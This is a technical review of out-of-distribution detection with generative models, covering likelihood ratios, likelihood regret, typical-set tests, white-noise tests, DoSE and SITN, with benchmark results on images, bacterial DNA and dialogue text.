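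The bacterial benchmark is harder and more realistic. Ren and colleagues built it from 11,672 genomes, cut into 250-letter fragments and classified by genus. The familiar data are ten genera discovered before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. Sixty genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 were available for tuning, and sixty discovered later formed the final test. A laboratory that trained a detector in 2011 would have faced a similar situation. The ratio was roughly independent of GC-content, as intended, and its AUROC of 0.755 beat every other method they tried, including an ensemble of 20 classifiers at 0.695. But at a true-positive rate of 80%, its false-positive rate was 47.4%.

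The ratio's performance also depended on how closely the new bacteria were related to those in the training data. Across the 60 test genera, its AUROC correlated at 0.57 with the genetic distance to the nearest training genus. The ratio scored 0.535, barely above chance, on *Lelliottia*, a close relative of genera in the training data, while the classifier ensemble scored 0.866. The ensemble also scored slightly higher on average on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, at 0.946, though it had the advantage of class labels.

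### Tuning the noise

Ren and colleagues chose the noise rate and the weight penalty by testing candidate settings on a second OOD set, different from the one in the final test, so the method needs more than normal data. This second set was NotMNIST (images of letters) for FashionMNIST, greyed copies of the dataset's own photographs for CIFAR-10, and genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 for bacteria. Tuning on greyed photographs may also have helped the method detect house numbers. Both have low pixel variance and high likelihood, so a setting that detects one has a good chance of detecting the other.

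They reply that simulated OOD data can substitute for real OOD data. They replaced 2% of the pixels in FashionMNIST images at random and chose the setting that best distinguished these images from intact ones. That setting, $\mu=0.1$ and $\lambda=100$, reached an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST, and they conclude that the method is easy to tune.

Their own tuning results make this doubtful. The table shows the AUROC of each setting on the two tuning sets.

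| Weight penalty $\lambda$ | NotMNIST, $\mu=0.1$ | NotMNIST, $\mu=0.2$ | NotMNIST, $\mu=0.3$ | Simulated, $\mu=0.1$ | Simulated, $\mu=0.2$ | Simulated, $\mu=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| 10 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.489 | 0.989 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| 100 | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.857 |

The setting chosen on simulated data scores 0.414 on NotMNIST, which is worse than chance. A gate tuned this way would catch handwritten digits but let printed letters through. The three settings that work on letters are among the four worst on simulated data. Even the best setting reaches only 0.798 on letters, far below the 0.994 on digits, and it uses a noise rate of 0.3, outside the recommended range.

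Simulation worked better for DNA. Ren and colleagues mutated 10% of the bases, because bacteria in the same family share about 90% of their sequence, and tuning on these mutated sequences led to the same setting as tuning on real genera. Random substitution is a fair imitation of how genomes diverge, but an image of a letter doesn't differ from an image of a shoe by random pixel changes, so there is less reason to expect the simulation to work for images.

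Small implementation choices mattered too. Rescaling the pixel values to between −1 and 1 before training lowered the AUROC on MNIST to 0.936.

### A model of images in general

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, trained their background model on 80 Million Tiny Images, a very large and varied collection of small pictures, instead of using noise. They argue that convolutional networks mostly learn local features common to all photographs, such as smooth patches, and that these features dominate the likelihood. As evidence, they found that Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images ranked images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. If so much of the likelihood comes from shared features, a model of images in general should be able to remove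 their contribution.

The table gives AUROCs for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. LSUN is a set of photographs of scenes.

| Unfamiliar data | Plain likelihood | Ratio to a Glow of Tiny Images | Ratio to a PixelCNN++ of Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.534 |

The last column shows how much the method depends on both models capturing the background equally well. PixelCNN++ generally assigns higher likelihoods than Glow, but its advantage is much larger on CIFAR images than on SVHN. Dividing by its likelihood therefore lowers the ratio most for the familiar CIFAR images, and the ratio ranks most pairs in the wrong order. The reverse combination, a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 divided by a Glow trained on Tiny Images, happened to work and scored 0.948 on SVHN. Using the same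 architecture for both models worked best on average.

Of the three sets, CIFAR-100 is the closest to what a gate would have to catch, because it contains ordinary photographs of other kinds of object. The ratio helps on this set, but its score of 0.668 is still weak. It scored 0.528 when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar data. An image compressor can also replace the second model, which turns the ratio into a correction for complexity.

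### A model with a short view

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, object that the split into background and semantic parts doesn't suit every image, and that random noise lacks a principled justification. Their second model is a local autoregressive model $p_l$, which predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. The full model $p_f$ uses all earlier pixels. They train both models on the same familiar images, so the method needs neither noise nor extra data.

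They treat the full model as the product of a local model and a non-local one, $p_f(x)\propto p_l(x)\,p_{nl}(x)$. An image then needs both plausible textures and a plausible overall arrangement to have a high likelihood. Rearranging gives the score,

$$p_{nl}(x)\propto\frac{p_f(x)}{p_l(x)},$$

and a low value marks an unfamiliar image. The view has to stay short, because as it widens the local model approaches the full one and the ratio becomes 1 for every image.

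The ratio works because what the full model has learnt about the arrangement of CIFAR-10 photographs is of almost no use on other images. On CIFAR-10, the full model averages 3.12 bits per dimension and the local one 3.25, a saving of 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per photograph. The saving is only 0.02 bits per dimension on CelebA and zero on SVHN, where both models average 2.13. The ratio scored 0.969 on SVHN and 0.949 on CelebA, compared with 0.113 and 0.602 for the full model's likelihood. With FashionMNIST as the familiar data, it scored 1.000 on both MNIST and Omniglot.

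In the running example, the frame of a single colour had the highest likelihood. Both models should predict such a frame easily, so its ratio would probably be near zero, and a gate could catch it. Zhang and colleagues excluded CIFAR-100 from their tests on the grounds that it shares classes with CIFAR-10, so their main results don't show how well the method works on closely related photographs.

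### Likelihood regret

Ratios with a separate background model work less well for variational autoencoders, as Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) report in *Likelihood Regret*. They suggest this is partly because an autoencoder's likelihoods are closer together. With models trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 1.40 bits per dimension for Glow and 1.18 for PixelCNN, but only 0.49 for the variational autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and so loses some of its detail.

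Their alternative compares the trained autoencoder with a version adjusted to the single input under test. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each image's code, and the score uses them in three steps:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the input $x$ under the trained model.
2. Freeze the decoder and adjust the mean and variance of the code, step by step, to make the likelihood of $x$ as high as possible.
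3. Subtract the first log-likelihood from the second.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\hat\tau(x))-\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the autoencoder's bound on the log-likelihood, $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$ are the trained decoder and encoder, and $\hat\tau(x)$ is the best code distribution for this one input. The encoder has had practice on familiar images, so its code should already be close to the best and the gain should be small. A large gain marks an unfamiliar input. Since the decoder stays fixed, an image that is easy to reproduce gets a high likelihood in both terms, and the advantage largely cancels. Adjusting the whole model would defeat the purpose, because a network can fit any single image very well.

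On samples of 1,000 images from each test set, regret raised the AUROC from 0.165 to 0.999 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.161 to 0.876 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Regret has no noise rate to tune and needs no second training run, but a gate would have to run an optimisation on every camera frame before letting the robot move.

### Dialogue text

Virtual assistants face a similar problem when users ask for things the assistants were not designed to do. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, adapted the background model to this case. They collected about 4,590 requests outside an existing assistant's range, such as a question about which colour goes with navy blue, and named the set ROSTD. To train the background model, they replaced words at random and found that a rate of 0.5 worked best,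 far above the rates for DNA and images. They tried drawing the replacement words with equal probability, in proportion to their frequency, and in proportion to the square root of their frequency.

The paper's results table contradicts its claim that the ratio always beats plain likelihood. For the model that uses no class labels, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.954 on ROSTD. The three kinds of noise gave 0.947, 0.936 and 0.964, so two of them made detection worse. All three raised the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. On SNIPS, a set of assistant requests in which some request types are treated as unfamiliar data, every kind of noise helped, and the best raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.940. Square-root sampling was best on ROSTD and plain frequency sampling on SNIPS, so the best kind of noise depended on the unfamiliar data, as it did with NotMNIST and MNIST.

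### Fine-tuned and base language models

Many organisations take a general language model and fine-tune it on their own documents, and so they already have two related models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the original as the background model. With $p_\theta$ for the base model and $p_{\theta'}$ for the fine-tuned one, their score is

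$$S(x)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)},$$

and a high value marks an unfamiliar text. It involves no artificial noise. The base model represents human language in general, and the score measures how much fine-tuning changed the probability of this particular text. They view plain likelihood as the same kind of ratio with a uniform distribution on top, which amounts to expecting unfamiliar inputs to be random strings of characters.

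Their first tests used texts from quite different sources. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on posts from internet newsgroups and tried to detect sentences from film reviews. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, and the likelihood ratio had 1.000. Plain likelihood failed because the review sentences are much shorter than the posts, and shorter texts get higher likelihoods, since each extra word multiplies in another probability below one. An earlier method that measures distances inside a pretrained network also scored 1.000, so this test is too easy to separate the better methods.

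Novel texts are harder to detect when they come from the same domain as the familiar ones. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.994 on ROSTD, from 0.912 to 0.993 on SNIPS and from 0.821 to 0.917 on CLINC150, a set of requests that has 150 familiar types. A method that used the class labels reached 0.982 on CLINC150. The ratio's false-positive rate on CLINC150 was 38.4% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

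Zhang and colleagues also tested the ratio as a spam filter, with a model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages. The AUROC rose from 0.721 to 0.991 on emails from the company Enron, but fell from 0.960 to 0.866 on text messages, and from 0.957 to 0.810 on text messages with a 13-billion-parameter model. They attribute the drop to spammers misspelling words on purpose, which gives the spam a low likelihood under the base model too. This weakness matters for a gate, which should stop garbled or corrupted input. Fine-tuning the second model on spam raised the AUROC to 1.000, but that again requires examples of what the detector should catch.

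In 2022, Jin and colleagues found that the same ratio performed worse than another method. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small model Jin's test used, GPT-2. Model size may well explain that result, but in Zhang and colleagues' own tests the 13-billion-parameter model was no better overall than the 7-billion-parameter one.

#### Routing questions

Specialised models often answer questions outside their field badly. When MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, was asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, it divided the number of states that have them, 30, by 50 and answered 30. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ratio to send mathematics questions to MetaMath and other questions to a general model.

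The question alone is usually too short to score well. They therefore let the specialised model write an answer $a$ to the question $q$ and compare four scores:

$$S_q=\frac{p_\theta(q)}{p_{\theta'}(q)},\quad S_a=\frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_{\theta'}(a)},\quad S_{q,a}=\frac{p_\theta(q,a)}{p_{\theta'}(q,a)},\quad S_{a\mid q}=\frac{S_{q,a}}{S_q}.$$

The table shows the AUROC of each when the unfamiliar questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. All the models have 7 billion parameters.

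| Familiar questions | Question $S_q$ | Answer $S_a$ | Both $S_{q,a}$ | Answer given question $S_{a\mid q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.112 | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.688 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| Law (casehold) | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |

The answer-only score $S_a$ is the best of the four only for law. Scoring the answer given the question works better for mathematics, and scoring the question alone works better for medicine. The paper describes $S_a$ as consistently the best, with every AUROC above 0.5, but its AUROC fell to 0.496 on GSM8K with a 13-billion-parameter MetaMath. Still, $S_a$ is the only one of the four that never falls far below chance. Choosing the best score for a new field would require labelled examples of unfamiliar questions.

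The paper proposes this routing in its conclusion but does not test it, and the detection figures suggest that it would often misroute questions. On GSM8K, with the better score $S_{a\mid q}$, a threshold that catches 95% of the SQuAD questions would also send away 97% of the mathematics questions. For law, with $S_a$, the figure is 37%. The specialised model also has to write a full answer before the router can decide whether to use it.

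*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists the likelihood ratio among the ways to detect OOD inputs with language models. It also cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that fine-tuning on familiar data can improve detection. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) applies a similar correction to telling machine-written text from human writing, where detectors that rely on plain likelihood tend to flag formal human prose. Adding the likelihood under a GPT-2 fine-tuned on human writing raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 against *New York Times* text. The higher figure uses the best weight for the second model, and detection of text from other generators got worse.

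## Typical-set tests (from June 2019)

A likelihood ratio needs a second model, or an optimisation run for every input. Nalisnick and colleagues used a single model and flagged inputs whose likelihood was either unusually low or unusually high. Under this rule, the high likelihood of a house number is a sign of novelty. They reasoned that samples from a high-dimensional distribution almost never fall in the region where its density is highest.

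### Why the most probable input almost never occurs

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. That sequence is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. Yet it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there are about 17 trillion sequences with ten tails and only one with none.

Information theory makes this precise with the typical set, an idea that goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. The entropy of a distribution, $\mathbb{H}[p]$, is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its own samples. A sequence of $N$ independent samples belongs to the typical set if its average comes within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

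$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\log p(x_n)-\mathbb{H}[p]\right|\le\epsilon.$$

If $N$ is large enough, the typical set has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, so almost every sequence that the distribution produces belongs to it. The sequence of 100 heads does not, because its probability is too high.

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the condition for a single input simplifies to

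$$\tfrac12\left|\,d-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right|\le\epsilon,$$

which describes the thin shell from the WAIC example, at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the mean. With unit variance and the 3,072 dimensions of a 32×32 colour image, its radius is about 55.4. At the centre, the left side of the inequality equals $d/2$, which means that the centre is 1,536 nats more probable than a point on the shell. The log-likelihood of the Gaussian's own samples varies with a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{d/2}$, or about 39 nats. A sample at the centre would therefore be a deviation of 39 standard deviations, and in practice it never happens.

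Samples concentrate in the shell because, as the radius increases, volume grows faster than density falls until the radius reaches the shell, and more slowly beyond it. Between radius 27.7 and radius 55.4, the volume inside the radius grows by a factor of about $e^{2129}$, while the density falls by a factor of about $e^{1152}$.

Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. That image has the highest density of all, but the samples never resemble it. They suspected the same of neural networks. An all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on the FashionMNIST model, yet the model never generated one, and the CIFAR-10 model never generated anything like a house number. If they are right, the likelihood paradox is compatible with an accurate model. (Choi and colleagues had considered typicality as an explanation for their own results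 with WAIC, but decided that it was not a crucial factor.)

### The test step by step

Nobody can derive the typical set of a large neural network on paper, so the test estimates it from data:

1. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, and use it as the entropy estimate $\hat{\mathbb{H}}$.
2. Draw 50 random batches of $M$ images each, with replacement, from familiar images held out of training.
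3. For each batch, compute the distance between its average negative log-likelihood and $\hat{\mathbb{H}}$.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
5. For a new batch $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_M$, compute the same distance,

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(\tilde x_m;\theta)-\hat{\mathbb{H}}\right|,$$

and flag the whole batch if it exceeds the threshold.

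Steps 2 to 4 are a bootstrap, which resamples existing data to estimate how much a statistic varies by chance. Steps 1 to 4 are done in advance, so a new input needs only one likelihood evaluation. The test needs no tuning on unfamiliar data, unlike the likelihood ratio, whose noise rate must be tuned on such data. With only 50 batches, the 99th percentile lies close to the largest distance drawn, so the threshold is rough, but Nalisnick and colleagues report that using more batches changed little.

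Step 1 estimates the entropy from training images, although in theory the average should be over images generated by the model, since the entropy is the model's. Nalisnick and colleagues found that using generated images worked worse. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged none of the batches of 10 or 25 printed letters, while the estimate from training images flagged 69% and 100%. The generated images' likelihoods were also more widely spread. In practice, the test therefore checks whether new inputs have the same average likelihood as the training data. An ordinary t-test on the same likelihoods did almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from flagging averages that are too high as well as too low.

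### Detection by batch size

The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The test wrongly flagged 0% to 2% of familiar batches for Glow and 3% to 5% for the other two models.

| Model and familiar data | Unfamiliar data | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
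| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variational autoencoder, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Larger batches reduce chance variation, since the average likelihood of ten independent images varies about a third as much as the likelihood of one. This only helps if the two data sets differ in average likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues show that their test is consistent, meaning that it always detects the difference given a large enough batch, unless the typical set of the unfamiliar data lies inside the model's own. Membership in a typical set depends only on likelihood, so the unfamiliar images need not look like the familiar ones. A model with higher entropy has a larger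 typical set, which can make such misses more likely.

PixelCNN assigned printed letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged the letters less often than the clothing. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at $M=150$, which Nalisnick and colleagues attributed to the overlap between the two sets. The test also failed with Glow trained on CelebA faces, a failure that overlap does not explain. CIFAR photographs had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could reject the photographs and keep the faces.

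The autoencoder's success on printed letters suggests that some of these misses come from the model, not the images. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares batches using the gradient of the likelihood at each image, also flagged every batch of ten letters under PixelCNN. However, it flagged only 27% of the batches of ten digits, while the typicality test flagged every one.

For Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues also tried Choi and colleagues' test, which measures how far a noise vector lies from the Gaussian shell. It flagged only 35% of SVHN batches at $M=25$ and none of the MNIST batches, possibly because it ignores the volume term.

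A robot could collect ten camera frames before each decision, but successive frames show nearly the same scene, and the bootstrap assumes independent images. If the ten frames were identical, their average score would vary as much as a single image's score, about three times as much as the threshold allows for. A threshold set for 1% false alarms would then stop the robot in about 40% of familiar scenes, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

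The test also classifies a batch as familiar unless the evidence against it is strong. When there is little evidence, as at $M=2$, most batches of house numbers pass. Nalisnick and colleagues say that a safety-critical application should instead assume a batch is unfamiliar unless there is strong evidence that it is familiar, which would require an additional data set of outliers.

### One image at a time

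A gate normally has to judge one input at a time. For this case, Serrà and colleagues computed a two-tailed score, which is the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average. The table shows this score for the PixelCNN++ from the running example, whose training images have an average log-likelihood of −2.20 bits per dimension.

| Image set | Average log-likelihood | Distance from training average | AUROC, plain | AUROC, two-tailed |
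|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | −0.25 | 1.95 | 0.006 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | −1.19 | 1.01 | 0.083 | 0.832 |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.27 | 0.07 | 0.526 | 0.540 |
| CelebA | −2.42 | 0.22 | 0.624 | 0.414 |
| Traffic signs | −2.51 | 0.31 | 0.599 | 0.657 |
| Random noise | −8.22 | 6.02 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two-tailed score catches both the flat frame from a failed camera and the noise, which no one-sided threshold could do, but it makes faces harder to detect. If face scores were as widely spread as those of familiar photographs, a shift of 0.22 would give an AUROC of about 0.53. The actual AUROC of 0.414 implies that face scores cluster more tightly, with a typical face closer to the average than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

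The AUROCs for plain likelihood also allow a rough estimate of how a two-sided test would perform. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the AUROCs for SVHN and CelebA both imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 bits per dimension. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then accept everything within 0.98 bits per dimension of the in-distribution mean. It would reject nearly all flat frames and about half of SVHN images, but it would reject CelebA images hardly more often than in-distribution ones.

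Results for faces vary between papers. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also tested a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and reported a two-sided AUROC of 0.77 on CelebA and 0.69 on SVHN. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) used a newer flow model and reported 0.421 and 0.790, close to the figures in the table. Differences in cropping and resizing might explain part of the gap. Bomatter and colleagues mention a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which blurred them, and 0.502 when they shrank the faces instead.

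Serrà and colleagues' comparison with other methods understates the original test's performance. It lists 0.140 for MNIST and 0.420 for SVHN among AUROCs, but these figures are the shares of two-image batches that the test detected at a false-alarm rate of 1% to 2%. Detecting 42% of unfamiliar batches at that rate is far better than chance, although an AUROC of 0.420 would be worse.

### Whether a single image can be typical

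Wang and colleagues object that the single-image test is justified by cases that don't resemble photographs. The Gaussian shell is thin because the squared distance from the centre is a sum of thousands of independent terms, whose fluctuations mostly cancel. Mathematicians have proved similar results for log-concave distributions, which have a single smooth peak, and for certain stationary sequences, whose statistics stay the same throughout. The distribution of natural images fits neither description. One can still define a band of log-likelihoods around the entropy, but it isn't guaranteed to be narrow.

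The running example suggests that the likelihoods of familiar images are widely spread. Their log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension, or about 1,060 nats per image, compared with 39 nats for a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 contains both simple images, such as a plane against a clear sky, and very busy ones, and their likelihoods differ greatly. When Bomatter and colleagues ran a test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, simple familiar photographs dominated the 150 images with the highest typicality scores. A gate using this score would therefore rank many familiar images among the most novel.

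Another option is to map each image back to a vector of independent noise values, where the Gaussian argument does hold. Wang and colleagues think this is too demanding, because making those values truly independent requires a far more accurate model than generating convincing pictures does.

### The white-noise test

Their own test requires a weaker property than independence. It treats an image as a sequence of 3,072 values and works as follows:

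1. Use an autoregressive model to predict each value from the earlier ones, and subtract the prediction from the actual value.
2. Divide each of these residuals by its usual size at that position in familiar images.
3. Measure how strongly the residuals correlate with those $l$ places later, for a range of lags $l$.
4. Combine the correlations $\hat\rho_l$ into the Box–Pierce statistic, a standard tool from time-series analysis, and treat a high value as a sign of novelty:

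$$Q=d\sum_{l}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}.$$

If the model predicts familiar images well, their residuals are white noise, meaning that the values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The model misses some of the structure in an unfamiliar image, so the residuals still show outlines of the object and neighbouring values correlate. The test needs only the model's average prediction for each value, not its full density, so it should be less sensitive to modelling errors. Wang and colleagues include only lags that are multiples of 96, which compare a value with others directly below it, because the other lags mostly added noise.

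The typicality test can miss dependence between residuals, as an artificial example shows. Suppose the first two residuals are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, and every later pair repeats them. The squares of all $d$ residuals add up to exactly $d$, so the sequence lies on the Gaussian shell and passes the typicality test. The white-noise test detects the repetition because each value equals the one two places earlier.

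The table compares AUROCs for single images. The linear version predicts each value as a weighted sum of the earlier ones, which amounts to fitting a Gaussian. The last row uses only the CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10.

| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Two-sided likelihood, neural network | White noise, neural network | White noise, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
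| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet / SVHN | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 / unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The linear version beats the neural network on five of the first six pairs. This is a good result for the method but a problem for the benchmarks, because a weighted sum of pixels cannot recognize faces or digits. The data sets evidently differ in texture and other low-level statistics. All three scores are close to chance in the last row, where the images come from the same source and differ mainly in what they show. Applying the linear test to the reconstruction errors of a variational autoencoder raised the AUROC in that row to 0.84. But when Wang and colleagues used a generative adversarial network to generate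 even more similar pairs of image sets, the white-noise test was no longer consistently better, and plain likelihood often matched or beat it. They doubt that any one test will work for every problem and suggest designing tests for particular ones.

Their Gaussian also reproduced the likelihood paradox. When it was fitted to CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN using plain likelihood. Just and Ghosal had reported 1.0 for the same kind of model on the same pair of datasets, so small differences in pixel preprocessing may reverse the result.

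### A better model with the same test

*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) keeps the typicality test but applies it to a more accurate density. It uses cascaded diffusion models, which generate a small, coarse image and then add detail in stages. The likelihood of such a model normally covers all the intermediate images together, and recovering the likelihood of the final image alone would take a great deal of computation. Li and colleagues avoid this by splitting each image with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail without stretching or shrinking volume. The likelihood of the image is then the product of the likelihoods of the stages, and training supplies a bound on it. A second version uses a Laplacian pyramid, another way of splitting an image by scale.

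The wavelet model reached 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.35 for Glow. With the typicality test at $M=1$, it had an AUROC of 0.74 on SVHN, and the pyramid version had 0.71. Li and colleagues list 0.46 for an earlier typicality test and 0.53 for an ordinary diffusion model. Both versions scored 1.0 on flat colours and random noise, which raises the wavelet model's average to 0.92. However, the older PixelCNN++ already handled those two sets almost perfectly with a two-tailed score, and it did better on SVHN, at 0.832. A better likelihood has therefore not clearly improved the single-image test, and these experiments include no faces or other photographs, where that test is weakest.

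### Several statistics at once

A flow's log-likelihood for an input can look normal even when the two terms that add up to it do not. Under Glow, for example, the noise and volume terms for SVHN deviate in opposite directions. Morningstar and colleagues built on this in 2021 with density of states estimation (DoSE), which uses several statistics of each input. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood and its two terms. DoSE estimates each statistic's distribution over the training data with a smoothed histogram, then adds the logarithms of the three densities. A low sum indicates an unfamiliar input.

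Bomatter and colleagues re-ran DoSE and the single-image typicality test on continuous normalizing flows, which belong to the same family as the rectified flow described earlier. The table compares the AUROCs of both methods with those of Signal in the Noise (SITN), which Bomatter and colleagues propose.

| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Plain likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
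| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

DoSE was better than typicality on every pair, but mostly by very little. One of its three statistics is the likelihood, so it also tends to flag very plain and very busy familiar images. These results come from a competing paper with a newer kind of model, and DoSE may do better in the settings it was designed for.

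### Signal in the Noise

SITN runs the flow backwards to turn an image into a noise vector, then checks whether the vector looks like Gaussian noise. It does not use the likelihood. If the flow is perfect and the image comes from the training distribution, the vector's 3,072 entries should behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. That many entries make a single image a large enough sample for ordinary statistical tests.

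The first test looks at the values regardless of their order. It sorts the $D$ entries of the vector as $Z_{(1)}\le\dots\le Z_{(D)}$ and compares them with the cumulative distribution $\Phi$ of the bell curve, using the Anderson–Darling statistic:

$$S_{\mathrm{AD}}=-D-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(Z_{(i)})+\ln\big(1-\Phi(Z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

The first test gives a high value if the entries have the wrong mean, spread or shape, whereas the shell test checks only the sum of their squares. The second test checks how the values are arranged. It computes the power spectrum, which measures how much of the pattern repeats at each frequency, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. Pure noise gives a ratio of about 1, while stripes or checkerboards concentrate power in a few frequencies and raise the ratio.

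To combine the two, SITN converts each statistic into its rank among held-out familiar images, from 0 to 1, and takes the larger:

$$S_{\mathrm{SITN}}=\max\big(\hat F_{\mathrm{AD}}(S_{\mathrm{AD}}),\,\hat F_{\mathrm{CV}}(S_{\mathrm{CV}})\big).$$

Here $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ is the spectral ratio and the $\hat F$ functions give the ranks. An image gets a high score if it fails even one of the tests.

SITN had the best AUROC on five of the six pairs, and its scores showed little relation to how well an image compresses. Its AUROC on CelebA under the CIFAR-10 model was still weak, at 0.671. If the scores for each dataset followed normal distributions of equal width, this would correspond to detecting about 15% of the faces at a 5% false-alarm rate.

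Bomatter and colleagues also tested the methods on 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, which are closer to what happens to a robot's camera. The average AUROC was 0.59 for plain likelihood, 0.69 for typicality, 0.78 for DoSE and 0.85 for SITN. On frost, the problem in the cold-store example, DoSE scored 0.91 and SITN 0.88, but typicality (0.71) did worse than plain likelihood (0.81). SITN was clearly the best on motion blur, at 0.90, but scored only 0.64 on fog and 0.60 on altered contrast.

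The first test flags images with large patches of a single colour, even familiar ones, because the flow fails to turn those patches into proper noise. This would help to catch a frame of one flat colour from a failed camera, but it could also stop a robot that faces a blank wall, even if its training images included many blank walls. Bomatter and colleagues suspect the network architecture is the cause and leave a remedy to future work.

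They also show how to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$. Half of the held-out familiar images supply the ranks for the two statistics, and the other half show how often the combined score reaches each level. With $n$ held-out images in total, the true false-alarm rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than

$$\alpha+4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

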